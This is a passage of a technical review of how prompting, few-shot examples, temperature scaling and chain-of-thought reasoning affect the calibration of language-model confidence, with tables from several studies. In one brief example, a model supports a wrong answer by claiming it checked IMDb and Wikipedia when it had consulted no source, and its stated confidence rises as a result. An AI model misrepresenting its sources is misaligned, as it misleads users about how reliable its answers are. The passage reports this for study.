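Wang and Stengel-Eskin start from what they call suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept whatever claim the prompt contains when it has little information about the topic. For example, a model might give 60% confidence to the claim that a certain person was born in 1980 and, in a separate request, 60% to the claim that the same person was born in 1990. The two claims cannot both be true, so the excess over 100% is a sign that the model is guessing. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rate ten possible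 answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.

Their method divides the confidence in the main claim $c_0$ by this total. If $f(c)$ is the model's confidence in claim $c$, and $C$ is the set of alternatives it has generated, then

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\,w_u(c)\,w_c(c)\right)}.$$

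The weight $w_u$ reduces the influence of alternatives that repeat one another, and $w_c$ reduces the influence of those that do not contradict the main claim. Both weights come from a small separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The maximum with 1 keeps the original confidence unchanged when the language model rates none of the alternatives as plausible.

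Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "born in 1980", the main claim, and then rates three alternatives: 0.6 for "born in 1990", 0.6 for "the birth year is 1990" and 0.4 for "born in 1985". All three contradict the main claim, so $w_c = 1$. Two of them mean the same thing, so each of those has $w_u = 0.5$. The total is

$$0.6 + 0.6(0.5) + 0.6(0.5) + 0.4 = 1.6,$$

and the normalised confidence is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. The full method, DINCO, averages this with sample agreement. If three of five sampled answers say 1980, the final confidence is (0.375 + 0.6)/2 ≈ 0.49.

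The table gives ECE and then AUROC for three models, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA or the harder factual questions of SimpleQA.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for the answer alone | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.409 / 0.617 |
| Ten guesses in one response | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Sample agreement | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
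| Normalised P(True) | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.105 / 0.662 |
| Normalised stated percentage | not given | 0.213 / 0.607 | 0.208 / 0.595 |
| DINCO with P(True) | 0.097 / 0.879 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

Normalising P(True) raised AUROC for all three models, and for three other small models on TriviaQA. It could do this because the divisor differs from question to question, which can change the order of the answers. This is good evidence that the right requests can reveal information that a single rating misses.

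The evidence is weaker for users who see only text and must rely on stated percentages. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report that normalisation improves these percentages too, but on SimpleQA they were still much worse than sample agreement for ranking answers. The normalised percentages had a low ECE in that test mostly because they were lower overall.

The same table casts doubt on the several-guesses prompt for newer models. Compared with P(True), asking for ten guesses at once gave a lower (better) ECE for only three of the six models, and a lower (worse) AUROC for five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for several guesses, because P(True) uses token probabilities and the guesses come with stated numbers. Still, it is hard to recommend the prompt for current models based on results with GPT-3.5.

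DINCO also requires more computation than a change of wording. It used five sampled answers and five alternatives, and needed 32% more computation than ten samples alone. On TriviaQA, however, agreement among samples did not match DINCO even with 100 samples.

### Cautious roles and ranges

In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six confidence prompts on open multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. One prompt was a plain request and two asked for reasoning. The other three asked the model to judge its own answer, to play a cautious expert, or to give a lower and an upper bound.

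At first sight, the cautious role helped a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a great deal. Its ECE was much lower on three general benchmarks than when the model judged its own answer:

| Benchmark | Judging its own answer: accuracy, ECE | Cautious role: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 68.6%, 0.205 | 80.4%, 0.067 |
| MMStar | 35.8%, 0.511 | 50.1%, 0.350 |
| ConBench | 62.6%, 0.260 | 74.7%, 0.110 |

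Accuracy rose by nearly as much as ECE fell. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, and this average fell only from 89% to 87% on MMBench and by two or three points on the other two benchmarks. The role therefore made the model more accurate, or the self-judging prompt had made it less accurate, but the role hardly lowered its confidence.

The cautious role made another model, MiniCPM-V 2.6, more confident. On questions about diagrams, ECE was 0.121 when the model judged its own answer and 0.320 with the role. Accuracy was seven points lower with the role, but that explains only about a third of the difference, so the rest must come from higher confidence.

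Neither prompt helped much with finding errors. Across four models and the three benchmarks in the table, all 24 AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.64. Asking for a range spread two models' confidences over lower values, as the cautious role did, but confidence fell for right and wrong answers alike. The range prompt also made results broadly worse on hard problems.

Dang and colleagues entered 50% when a response contained no readable confidence. This could distort comparisons between prompts, because a prompt whose format a model often fails to follow would appear to produce more modest confidences.

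Together with the results of Xiong and colleagues, this suggests that rewording a single request mostly shifts the model's stated confidence, sometimes not in the intended direction. Ranking improves more clearly with methods that make the model consider other answers, especially when it rates each one separately.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting works differently because its examples usually contain no information about confidence. They show the model the task, the allowed answers and the expected answer length. Researchers call the resulting improvement in-context learning, although the model's weights do not change.

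In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the token probability of the answer with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They drew new examples for each question and repeated each experiment ten times. They mainly tested Meta's original LLaMA models, which are base models. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy and ECE in classifying film reviews (SST-2), judging whether a text implies a statement (CB) and sorting news by topic (AGNews).

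| Examples | SST-2 | CB | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7%, 0.083 | 50.0%, 0.069 | 37%, 0.261 |
| 1 | 93.0%, 0.163 | 69.6%, 0.312 | 83.0%, 0.043 |
| 2 | 94.0%, 0.139 | 78.9%, 0.216 | 81.7%, 0.049 |
| 4 | 96.4%, 0.112 | 81.4%, 0.192 | 82.1%, 0.049 |
| 8 | 96.4%, 0.080 | 79.6%, 0.181 | 85.5%, 0.047 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration error rises and then falls as the number of examples increases. The error followed this pattern on SST-2 and CB, but on AGNews the first example removed most of it.

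On SST-2, the rise in ECE came mostly from underconfidence. At 93% accuracy, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.07 to ECE, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. At least 0.093 of the 0.163 must therefore have come from confidence that was too low. A plausible explanation is that one example showed the model which labels to use, so accuracy jumped, but its probabilities were still spread between the labels. Further examples raised its confidence towards its accuracy.

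Examples can also shift confidence without adding any knowledge. They can move probability from other words to the permitted labels, or favour a label that appears often or last, a form of the label bias that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues corrected in GPT-3. In a control experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had 74.0% accuracy on SST-2 and an ECE of 0.098 with one example, and 95.4% and 0.064 with eight different examples. The researchers also filled the prompt by repeating a single example, which added no new information. One version of the repetition gave 82.0% and 0.111, while another gave 60.7% and 0.219, more than double the ECE with one unrepeated example.

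*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for instruction-tuned models. The researchers tested 12 models with each of four prompt styles (a plain question, a request for a stated probability, step-by-step reasoning and six solved examples) on four sets of open-ended questions. They measured token probability by simply multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer.

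On Natural Questions, the hardest of the four sets, the solved examples lowered ECE for each of the five largest models, from an average of 0.422 with the plain question to 0.266. They also lowered AUROC for all five, from an average of 0.711 to 0.595. The models' confidence was closer to their accuracy but much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the drop in ECE came from higher accuracy, since few-shot prompts raised accuracy more than the other styles did.

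The length of the answers may explain part of the change in confidence. Xia and colleagues mention that answers to few-shot prompts tend to be longer. Without length normalisation, longer answers would have lower confidence whether or not they were correct, and variation in length would make confidence less useful for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Examples do not always lower ECE. In one test with the older Llama 2 7B, they raised it from 0.296 to 0.419.

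The paper nevertheless names few-shot prompting as the best style for calibration, because few-shot prompts gave the best result 546 times, more than twice as often as any other style. But most of the methods in that count are separate small models trained to predict whether an answer is correct, so the count is weak evidence about the confidence of the language models themselves.

In the same data, asking for a stated probability hardly affected the token probability of the answer. Average ECE was 0.435 with the request and 0.422 without it, and AUROC was 0.703 with it and 0.711 without.

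Users with a few labelled examples could also fine-tune the model on them. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared in-context learning with and without fine-tuning for instruction-tuned models when data are scarce, and found miscalibration with every method. Combining a model's predictions over several prompts or sets of examples, and relying on the highest probability, gave well-calibrated results with comparable or better accuracy. This is consistent with other evidence that a model's confidence depends partly on accidental features of the prompt.

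### Temperature scaling as a rival to better prompts

If a prompt's main effect is to lower the numbers, a simple calculation can do the same job. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with a single constant $T$, which a researcher fits on questions with known answers and then applies to new ones. (This has nothing to do with changing the temperature at which the model samples its text.) For a confidence $c$, the adjusted value is

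$$c_T = \frac{c^{1/T}}{c^{1/T} + (1-c)^{1/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\ln p$ on the questions with known answers, where $p$, the probability given to what actually happened, is $c_T$ if the answer was right and $1 - c_T$ if it was wrong.

If a model gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the best value of $T$ is about 3.5, which lowers the confidence to 70% and ECE from 0.25 to 0. AUROC stays at 0.5 because the adjustment never changes the order of the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the same method raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. The chosen option stays the same, so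 accuracy does too, but the ranking of questions by confidence can change slightly.

The results of Xia and colleagues allow a direct comparison with prompting. They report ECE after temperature scaling. They also tried Platt scaling, which replaces a raw probability $p$ with $\sigma(ap + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The table averages their figures for the five largest models on Natural Questions.

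| Confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, plain question | 0.422 | 0.237 | 0.404 | 0.711 |
| Token probability, six examples | 0.266 | 0.113 | 0.320 | 0.595 |
| Stated probability | 0.452 | 0.125 | 0.421 | 0.697 |
| Token probability, plain question, Platt scaling | 0.256 | not comparable | 0.288 | 0.711 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of stated probabilities from 0.452 to 0.125 without lowering AUROC. This reduction in ECE was larger than the one token probability showed when six examples were added to the prompt. Platt scaling of the token probability from the plain question gave about the same ECE as adding the six examples, with a better Brier score and without the drop in AUROC that the examples caused.

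Even so, the comparison probably understates what corrections like Platt scaling can do. A model that assigns 50% confidence to every answer has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, which is better than every score in the table. Platt scaling can produce that constant by setting $a$ and $b$ to zero, so a well-fitted version should have scored about 0.25 or lower.

Temperature scaling can lower a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it, and on a question set this hard, many high-confidence answers are right less than half the time. This may be why temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.237 for token probability after the plain question.

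Temperature scaling also works less well when a model is overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others. Zhang and colleagues applied it to few-shot prompts for the base model Llama 2 7B. With one example in the prompt, ECE on SST-2 was 0.223, and fitting a separate temperature for each exact prompt lowered it only to 0.176. Scaling-binning, a more flexible correction, lowered it to 0.004. This method fits a curve to the confidences, divides the curve's outputs into equal-count bins and replaces each output with the average for its bin. Its success suggests that the error varied across confidence levels in a way that a single constant could not correct.

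A correction should also be refitted when the prompt changes. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature on prompts without examples and applied it to AGNews prompts with three examples, ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.160.

Fitted corrections that combine several signals can make ranking worse. Dang and colleagues trained a formula on held-out questions to merge token probability with stated confidence, then shifted the result so that average confidence matched accuracy. For one model on MMMU-Pro, a hard set of university-level questions with images, ECE fell from 0.419 with stated confidence alone to 0.024, but AUROC also fell, from 0.704 to 0.605.

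The main advantage of prompting is that it needs no labelled questions. Someone who has a few hundred can choose the prompt with the best AUROC and acceptable accuracy, even if its ECE is poor, and then fit a correction for that prompt. Choosing by raw ECE could instead select the prompt with six solved examples on Natural Questions, and rescaling its confidences without changing their order would not recover the lost AUROC.

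## Whether chain-of-thought prompting makes confidence more reliable

Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning often make answers more accurate, and it seems natural that they should make confidence more reliable too. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes the intuition that a model that writes out its steps can break up a hard problem and catch arithmetic mistakes. The steps are also evidence about the answer. If a model calculates that a school needs 7.3 buses, something has probably gone wrong, and the model can take this into account when it gives its confidence after the steps.

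*CALIBER* treats confidence before and after reasoning as two different quantities. Confidence before reasoning concerns whether the model can solve the question, while confidence after reasoning concerns whether the answer it reached is correct. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its confidence before reasoning can't separate those 70 from the other 30. Its best calibrated confidence is then 70% on every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. After reasoning, 60 of its chains are coherent and 57 of those reach the right answer, while 40 contain a visible gap and 13 of those reach the right answer. If the model's confidence took the gaps into account, it could be 95% for the coherent chains and 32.5% for the others. The Brier score would fall to 0.116 and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.86.

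In early tests, Tian and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement in calibration from reasoning prompts, and Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning could harm it.

### What the final token measures

When a model answers after writing a chain of thought, the answer's token probability shows how well the answer follows from the chain, which may itself be wrong. The model predicts the answer from the question and the chain together, so if the chain ends "so the total is 17", "17" is nearly certain to come next. Its probability would be just as high if the model had made a mistake three lines earlier.

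Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. Six chains end in A and four in B, and in each run the final token has a probability of 0.99. Anyone who looks at a single run sees 99% confidence, whichever answer it gave. Sample agreement gives A a confidence of 0.6. The two figures are consistent, because the probability of A given only the question $x$ is an average over all the chains $r$ that the model might write:

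$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r) \approx 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.6.$$

A single run gives $P(A \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer A, for only one chain r. The model's uncertainty is in $P(r \mid x)$, its choice among chains, and almost none remains by the last token. If A is correct, single runs are right 60% of the time but give their answers 99% confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the chain would not help, because the product would be tiny and depend mostly on wording.

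This probably explains the very high token-probability errors that Miao and Ungar found on mathematics. The argument applies less directly to stated confidence and P(True), which require the model to judge its answer instead of repeating it. But a persuasive chain of thought could sway that judgement too.

### A comparison of three measures on questions about images

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested the argument on models that accept images as well as text. They gave four instruction-tuned models (Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL) four sets of questions, with and without a request to think step by step. The questions covered cat and dog breeds, general knowledge related to photographs (OK-VQA), mathematics with diagrams (MathVista) and university-level subjects (MMMU-Pro).

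They compared three measures of confidence: the product of the answer's token probabilities, agreement among ten responses, and a version of P(True), which is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked "Are you confident in your answer?" In the reasoning condition, the model also reasoned about its confidence before answering yes or no.

Besides ECE, they used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The ratio tracks how fast the error rate falls as a user discards the least confident answers, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table averages their results over the 16 combinations of model and question set.

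| Measure | ECE, direct answer | ECE, reasoning | Ranking, direct answer | Ranking, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| P(True), yes/no | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Sample agreement | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Reasoning raised the ECE of token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations and lowered that of sample agreement in all 16. Token probability had the lowest ECE of the three measures in 13 combinations without reasoning, and sample agreement had the lowest in 13 with it. Switching from token probability without reasoning to sample agreement with reasoning would have left the average ECE about the same (0.24 instead of 0.25) and required ten responses per question. The best average ranking was worse with reasoning than without it.

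Lower accuracy explains some of the increases in ECE. On OK-VQA, reasoning made all four models less accurate, by 3 to 11 points. But a drop in accuracy cannot explain the result for InternVL3 on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy rose by one point while the ECE of token probability rose from 0.168 to 0.468. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 46% to 77%.

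The same calculation suggests that agreement became a more reliable measure of confidence in two ways. On MathVista, the accuracy of the smaller Qwen model's majority answer rose from 64% to 74%, while agreement stayed near 88%. On MMMU-Pro, Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, but its agreement fell from about 94% to 75%. Gemma had been repeating the same wrong answers, and reasoning made its answers vary more, which makes errors easier to detect.

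Reasoning made agreement worse at ranking the breed answers for all four models, but better in the other 12 combinations. Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust under reasoning, but that needs qualifying for ranking. Naming a breed takes little reasoning, so extra chains may add variation unrelated to whether the answer is right.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the ECE of P(True) fell for every model on mathematics and on university-level subjects, and rose for every model on general knowledge.

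### Evidence that the chain gives away the answer

Ranking may also fall because reasoning corrects the mistakes a model made with low confidence and leaves the ones it made with high confidence. Confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones less well, even if the chain had no effect on the final token.

Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the smaller Qwen model had mentioned its final answer in its chain of thought. They masked each mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens.

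| Text before the answer | Ranking by token probability |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full chain | 0.141 |
| Chain with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Chain with the answer masked | 0.475 |

Hiding the answer in the chain restored nearly all of the lost ranking. The selection of errors cannot explain this recovery, because the last three rows cover the same answers. This is good evidence that repeating the answer in the chain inflates its probability. The result is less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens badly damaged the ranking, perhaps because it removed numbers needed for the calculation.

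Other measurements fit the same explanation. Answers that appeared more often in the chain had higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers, while P(True) and agreement were almost unrelated to the number of mentions. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so chain length did not cause the higher probabilities. In the smaller Qwen model's chains on MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

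The ranking of answers by confidence gets worse when chains of thought differ in ways that have little to do with correctness, such as how often each one repeats its conclusion, and when confidences bunch near 100%. An equal rise in confidence for right and wrong answers would not by itself make the ranking worse.

### Text-only models and hallucination detectors

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) studied text-only models using three reasoning prompts. They asked the model to think step by step, to identify which subproblems it had to solve first, or to give steps that each carried out as many basic operations as possible.

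The first experiments used multiple-choice questions and the token probabilities of the options. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% but lowered AUROC from 0.800 to 0.761. AUROC fell with all three prompts on all three question sets. Some of these figures are based on few errors. On ARC-Challenge, the model got 97.7% of 1,172 questions right with the step-by-step prompt, and only 27 wrong.

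The accuracies are also surprisingly high for a small model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an average MMLU accuracy of 72.9% across six chat models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The direction of the change is therefore more credible than its exact size.

The main experiment tested eight hallucination detectors, which are scores meant to flag false answers. Some of these scores are also confidence measures. Perplexity, for example, is the inverse of length-normalised token probability. Cheng and colleagues compared each detector's AUROC with and without each reasoning prompt for four models, one of them trained to reason, on three sets of factual questions and a news summarisation task. They marked every response in two ways, by how much its wording overlapped with the reference and by how similar it was in meaning.

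They report that AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. Their tables contain results for only 726 of these, because they omit stated confidence for one model and for the summaries, so the share is closer to 61%. It varies by detector:

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | stated confidence | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | the model's own check of a response against other samples | 71% |
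| In-Context Sharpness | how concentrated the activations are over the prompt | 71% |
| Perplexity | token probability | 67% |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | contradictions between samples | 58% |
| Hidden Score | the spread of activations within one response | 55% |
| EigenScore | differences in meaning between samples | 50% |
| Attention Score | which parts of the text the model attends to | 43% |

EigenScore fell in about half of the comparisons, as expected if reasoning neither helped nor harmed it on average. Token probability and the model's judgements of its own answers did worse. These results broadly agree with the image study, although agreement-based detectors did not improve here.

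A chain of thought can influence a model's stated confidence. In one example, a model asked for Walter Matthau's first film gave a wrong answer and supported it by mentioning reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, although it had not consulted any source. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Chain-of-thought prompting has a modest overall effect, which depends on how answers are marked. AUROC fell in 67% of comparisons when answers were marked by wording and in 54% when they were marked by meaning. Neither marking method matched human judgement closely, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.69 in a check of 150 responses.

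Cheng and colleagues also report that reasoning raised ECE in most settings, but this result is weak evidence about confidence. Most of the detectors do not produce probabilities, so the researchers rescaled each detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing ECE. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions, with answers graded by meaning, the step-by-step prompt raised the ECE of perplexity from 0.20 to 0.67 as accuracy rose from 40% to 77%. The subproblem prompt left accuracy nearly unchanged at 39%, and ECE was 0.17.

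### When sample agreement is too low

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives another reason to expect chain-of-thought reasoning to harm calibration. It predicts calibrated agreement among a base model's sampled answers only where the model can predict those answers before generating them, and on a long word problem a model usually can't do so without working through the steps.

Suppose that a base model's chains of thought agree 60% of the time on questions where the most common answer is right 95% of the time. Shifting probability towards the most common answer would reduce the model's loss, but the model would have to favour that answer before calculating it, so the miscalibration can survive training. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning is powerful because it lets a model reach answers it could not have produced immediately, and that their argument for calibration fails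 here for the same reason.

The theory predicts only that calibration can fail, not that it must or in which direction. To find out, the researchers included chain-of-thought prompts in some of their more than 650 evaluations. They used these prompts only for mathematics, on GSM8K and on OpenMathInstruct, which has mostly competition-level problems. Each prompt included five worked examples.

Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned, and they were underconfident on both sets. They were well calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the poor calibration.

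The underconfidence comes from how the test grades answers. It grades the model's most common answer and uses that answer's share of the 50 responses as the confidence. If each chain is right 60% of the time and the mistakes are spread over many different numbers, the right number will almost always be the most common, so confidence will be about 60% and accuracy close to 100%. In the earlier example with six chains for A and four for B, 0.6 may accurately predict how often a single chain is right but still be much too low as the confidence in the majority answer.

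Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. Across the underconfident cases, calibration error tended to shrink only as accuracy approached 100%.

These findings seem to contradict the image study, in which reasoning always improved the calibration of agreement, but the models' different starting points may explain why. The image models were instruction-tuned, and when they answered directly, they agreed with themselves far more often than they were right. Reasoning reduced this overconfidence by spreading out their answers or making the majority answer more accurate. The same changes would make an already calibrated base model underconfident. Neither study tested this explanation.

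### A lower ECE with larger individual errors

A reasoning prompt can appear to improve calibration on one measure and worsen it on another. In an older study, *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared prompts for GPT-3 on 229 yes/no questions that require reasoning and 100 factual ones. They reported ECE and MacroCE, which is the average of the errors on right answers and on wrong ones. Several reasoning prompts lowered ECE but raised MacroCE.

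An invented example shows how this can happen. With a plain prompt, a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives another 50 at 70% confidence and gets 20 right. With a reasoning prompt, it gives all 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75 right.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning | 75% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

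Accuracy rose more than average confidence did, so ECE fell. MacroCE rose because the model's average confidence in its wrong answers increased from 75% to 90%. At 90% confidence, a right answer is underconfident by 10 points and a wrong one is overconfident by 90. These errors partly cancel within a bin in ECE, but they don't cancel in MacroCE.

Part of the conflict in the real data arises because Zhao and colleagues averaged their results for token probability and P(True). The separate figures, shown in percent in the table, look different. The MacroCE values seem to be the sum of the two errors instead of their mean, since one average in the study exceeds 100, but this does not affect comparisons between prompts.

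| Prompt | Accuracy | Token probability: ECE, MacroCE | P(True): ECE, MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60.3 | 25.5, 67.8 | 35.1, 41.5 |
| Step by step | 67.2 | 25.0, 82.6 | 34.3, 42.0 |
| Self-Ask | 60.7 | 17.6, 58.5 | 35.3, 74.7 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0 | 13.9, 52.9 | 31.6, 41.0 |

Self-Ask has the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions. It improved the calibration of token probability on both ECE and MacroCE, but left P(True) with almost the same ECE and a much worse MacroCE. Averaging the two confidence measures made ECE and MacroCE appear to conflict. They conflict within a single confidence measure only under the step-by-step prompt. With that prompt, the ECE of token probability hardly changed although accuracy rose by seven points, which suggests that confidence rose by about as much.

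The study also demonstrates the conditioning problem by accident. In one method, GPT-3 answered ten times and took a majority vote. The researchers measured confidence by the token probability of the final answer, which the model gave with all ten candidates in its context, rather than by the share of votes. Accuracy was 63.3% and ECE was 35.9%, which implies an average confidence of about 99% if the model was overconfident throughout.

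The study's own prompt, Fact-and-Reflection, asks the model for relevant facts and their sources, then for reasoning about those facts, and finally for an answer. Its design draws on psychological research on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first piece of information. Of the prompts tested, it had the lowest ECE for both confidence measures, and its gain in accuracy was too small to explain all of the improvement in the ECE of token probability. It also lowered that ECE in three open models with 13 billion parameters each, for example from 19.4% to 11.1% in Vicuna.

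One reason may be that the prompt led GPT-3 to express doubt more often. It added a remark such as "there is not yet sufficient evidence" to 8.8% of its answers, compared with 3.9% after the step-by-step prompt. Only 25% of the answers with such remarks were right, compared with 67% of the others. After the step-by-step prompt, 60% of the answers with such remarks were right, compared with 70% of the others, so the remarks were a much weaker sign of error.

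These results come from 329 questions and a model that is now obsolete, and 8.8% of the answers is only about 29 answers. The gain also depended on exactly what the prompt asked for. Average ECE was 30.3% with the plain prompt and 22.8% with the full one, but it rose to between 26.4% and 29.5% when the full prompt left out the sources or the reflection, or asked for an extra explanation. With so few questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

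### Which measure to use with a reasoning prompt

Chain-of-thought prompting mostly does not make token probability a more reliable measure of confidence. After a chain of thought, token probability is usually overconfident and a poor guide to errors. An alternative is to read the token probability of a direct answer before the model reasons, which gave the best average ranking in the image study. However, that probability applies only to the direct answer, and the model may give a different answer after reasoning.

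Sample agreement is the best-supported confidence measure for instruction-tuned models on multi-step problems, but it requires generating many more tokens. On MathVista, the smaller Qwen model wrote about 170 tokens of reasoning per question, so ten chains would take roughly 1,700 tokens, compared with one or two for a direct answer. On easy mathematics, agreement is likely to understate how often the majority answer is correct, but a fitted correction can raise the estimate.

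The evidence is mixed on whether chain-of-thought prompting makes a model's judgement of its own answer more reliable. Reasoning improved the calibration of the yes/no form of P(True) on mathematics and university-level questions but worsened it on general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning usually made stated confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on factual questions. Both measures need only one reasoning chain, so when generating ten is impractical, they are worth testing on questions with verified answers that resemble those the model will face.

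## Reasoning models and the length of thinking

The long chains of thought that reasoning models write often contain false starts, checks and changes of direction. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning improves calibration by comparing reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same family, and by varying how long a single model can think. The two comparisons can give different results because a reasoning model differs from its ordinary counterpart in both training and response length. Most of these studies measure stated confidence, since token probabilities are generally unavailable for commercial reasoning models.

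### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested six open reasoning models from four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and of SuperGPQA, a hard test of graduate-level subjects.

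The researchers gave every model the same instructions: reason step by step, assess its confidence, then choose one of ten phrases from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The ordinary models therefore wrote chains of thought too, so the study compares two kinds of chain rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence unprompted, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their chains that got them to do so.

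Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better than the ordinary model on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. Accuracy was nearly equal (71.8% and 72.7%), so it can't explain the difference in ECE. The ordinary model gave a confidence of 85% or 95% for more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range, though its confidence was rarely below 55%.

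The count of 33 should be 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, for all four measures on all six sets, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of these two models would give 26 of 30, so the general result doesn't depend on the duplicated figures.

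On the harder sets, reasoning also raised accuracy, which by itself lowers the ECE of an overconfident model. EXAONE Deep, for example, scored 80.9% on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, 21 points above EXAONE 3.5. The factual sets are a fairer test because reasoning raises accuracy little there. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246). If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence was about 89% for GLM-4 and 78% for GLM-Z1.

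For some pairs, it is less certain that the reasoning model also ranks its answers better. Across five fresh samples of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen's average AUROC was 0.789 and Qwen2.5's was 0.774, with standard deviations of about 0.02. Their ECEs differed much more clearly, at 0.051 and 0.100 respectively. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, no model had an AUROC above 0.6.

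In three comparisons on the hard sets, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned because ordinary models tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the closest one. But a missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, so a model is right to lower its confidence in that case. AUROC also does not favour a model for using only two values, because it counts ties as half.

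### The format of the confidence

The size of the advantage depends on how the models express their confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the test twice, once with the phrases but no percentages and once with a bare probability such as 0.95. The table gives their results on NonambigQA, with the ordinary model first in each pair. The Qwen3 figures here do not duplicate QwQ's.

| Ordinary → reasoning | ECE, phrases | ECE, bare probability | AUROC, bare probability |
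|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
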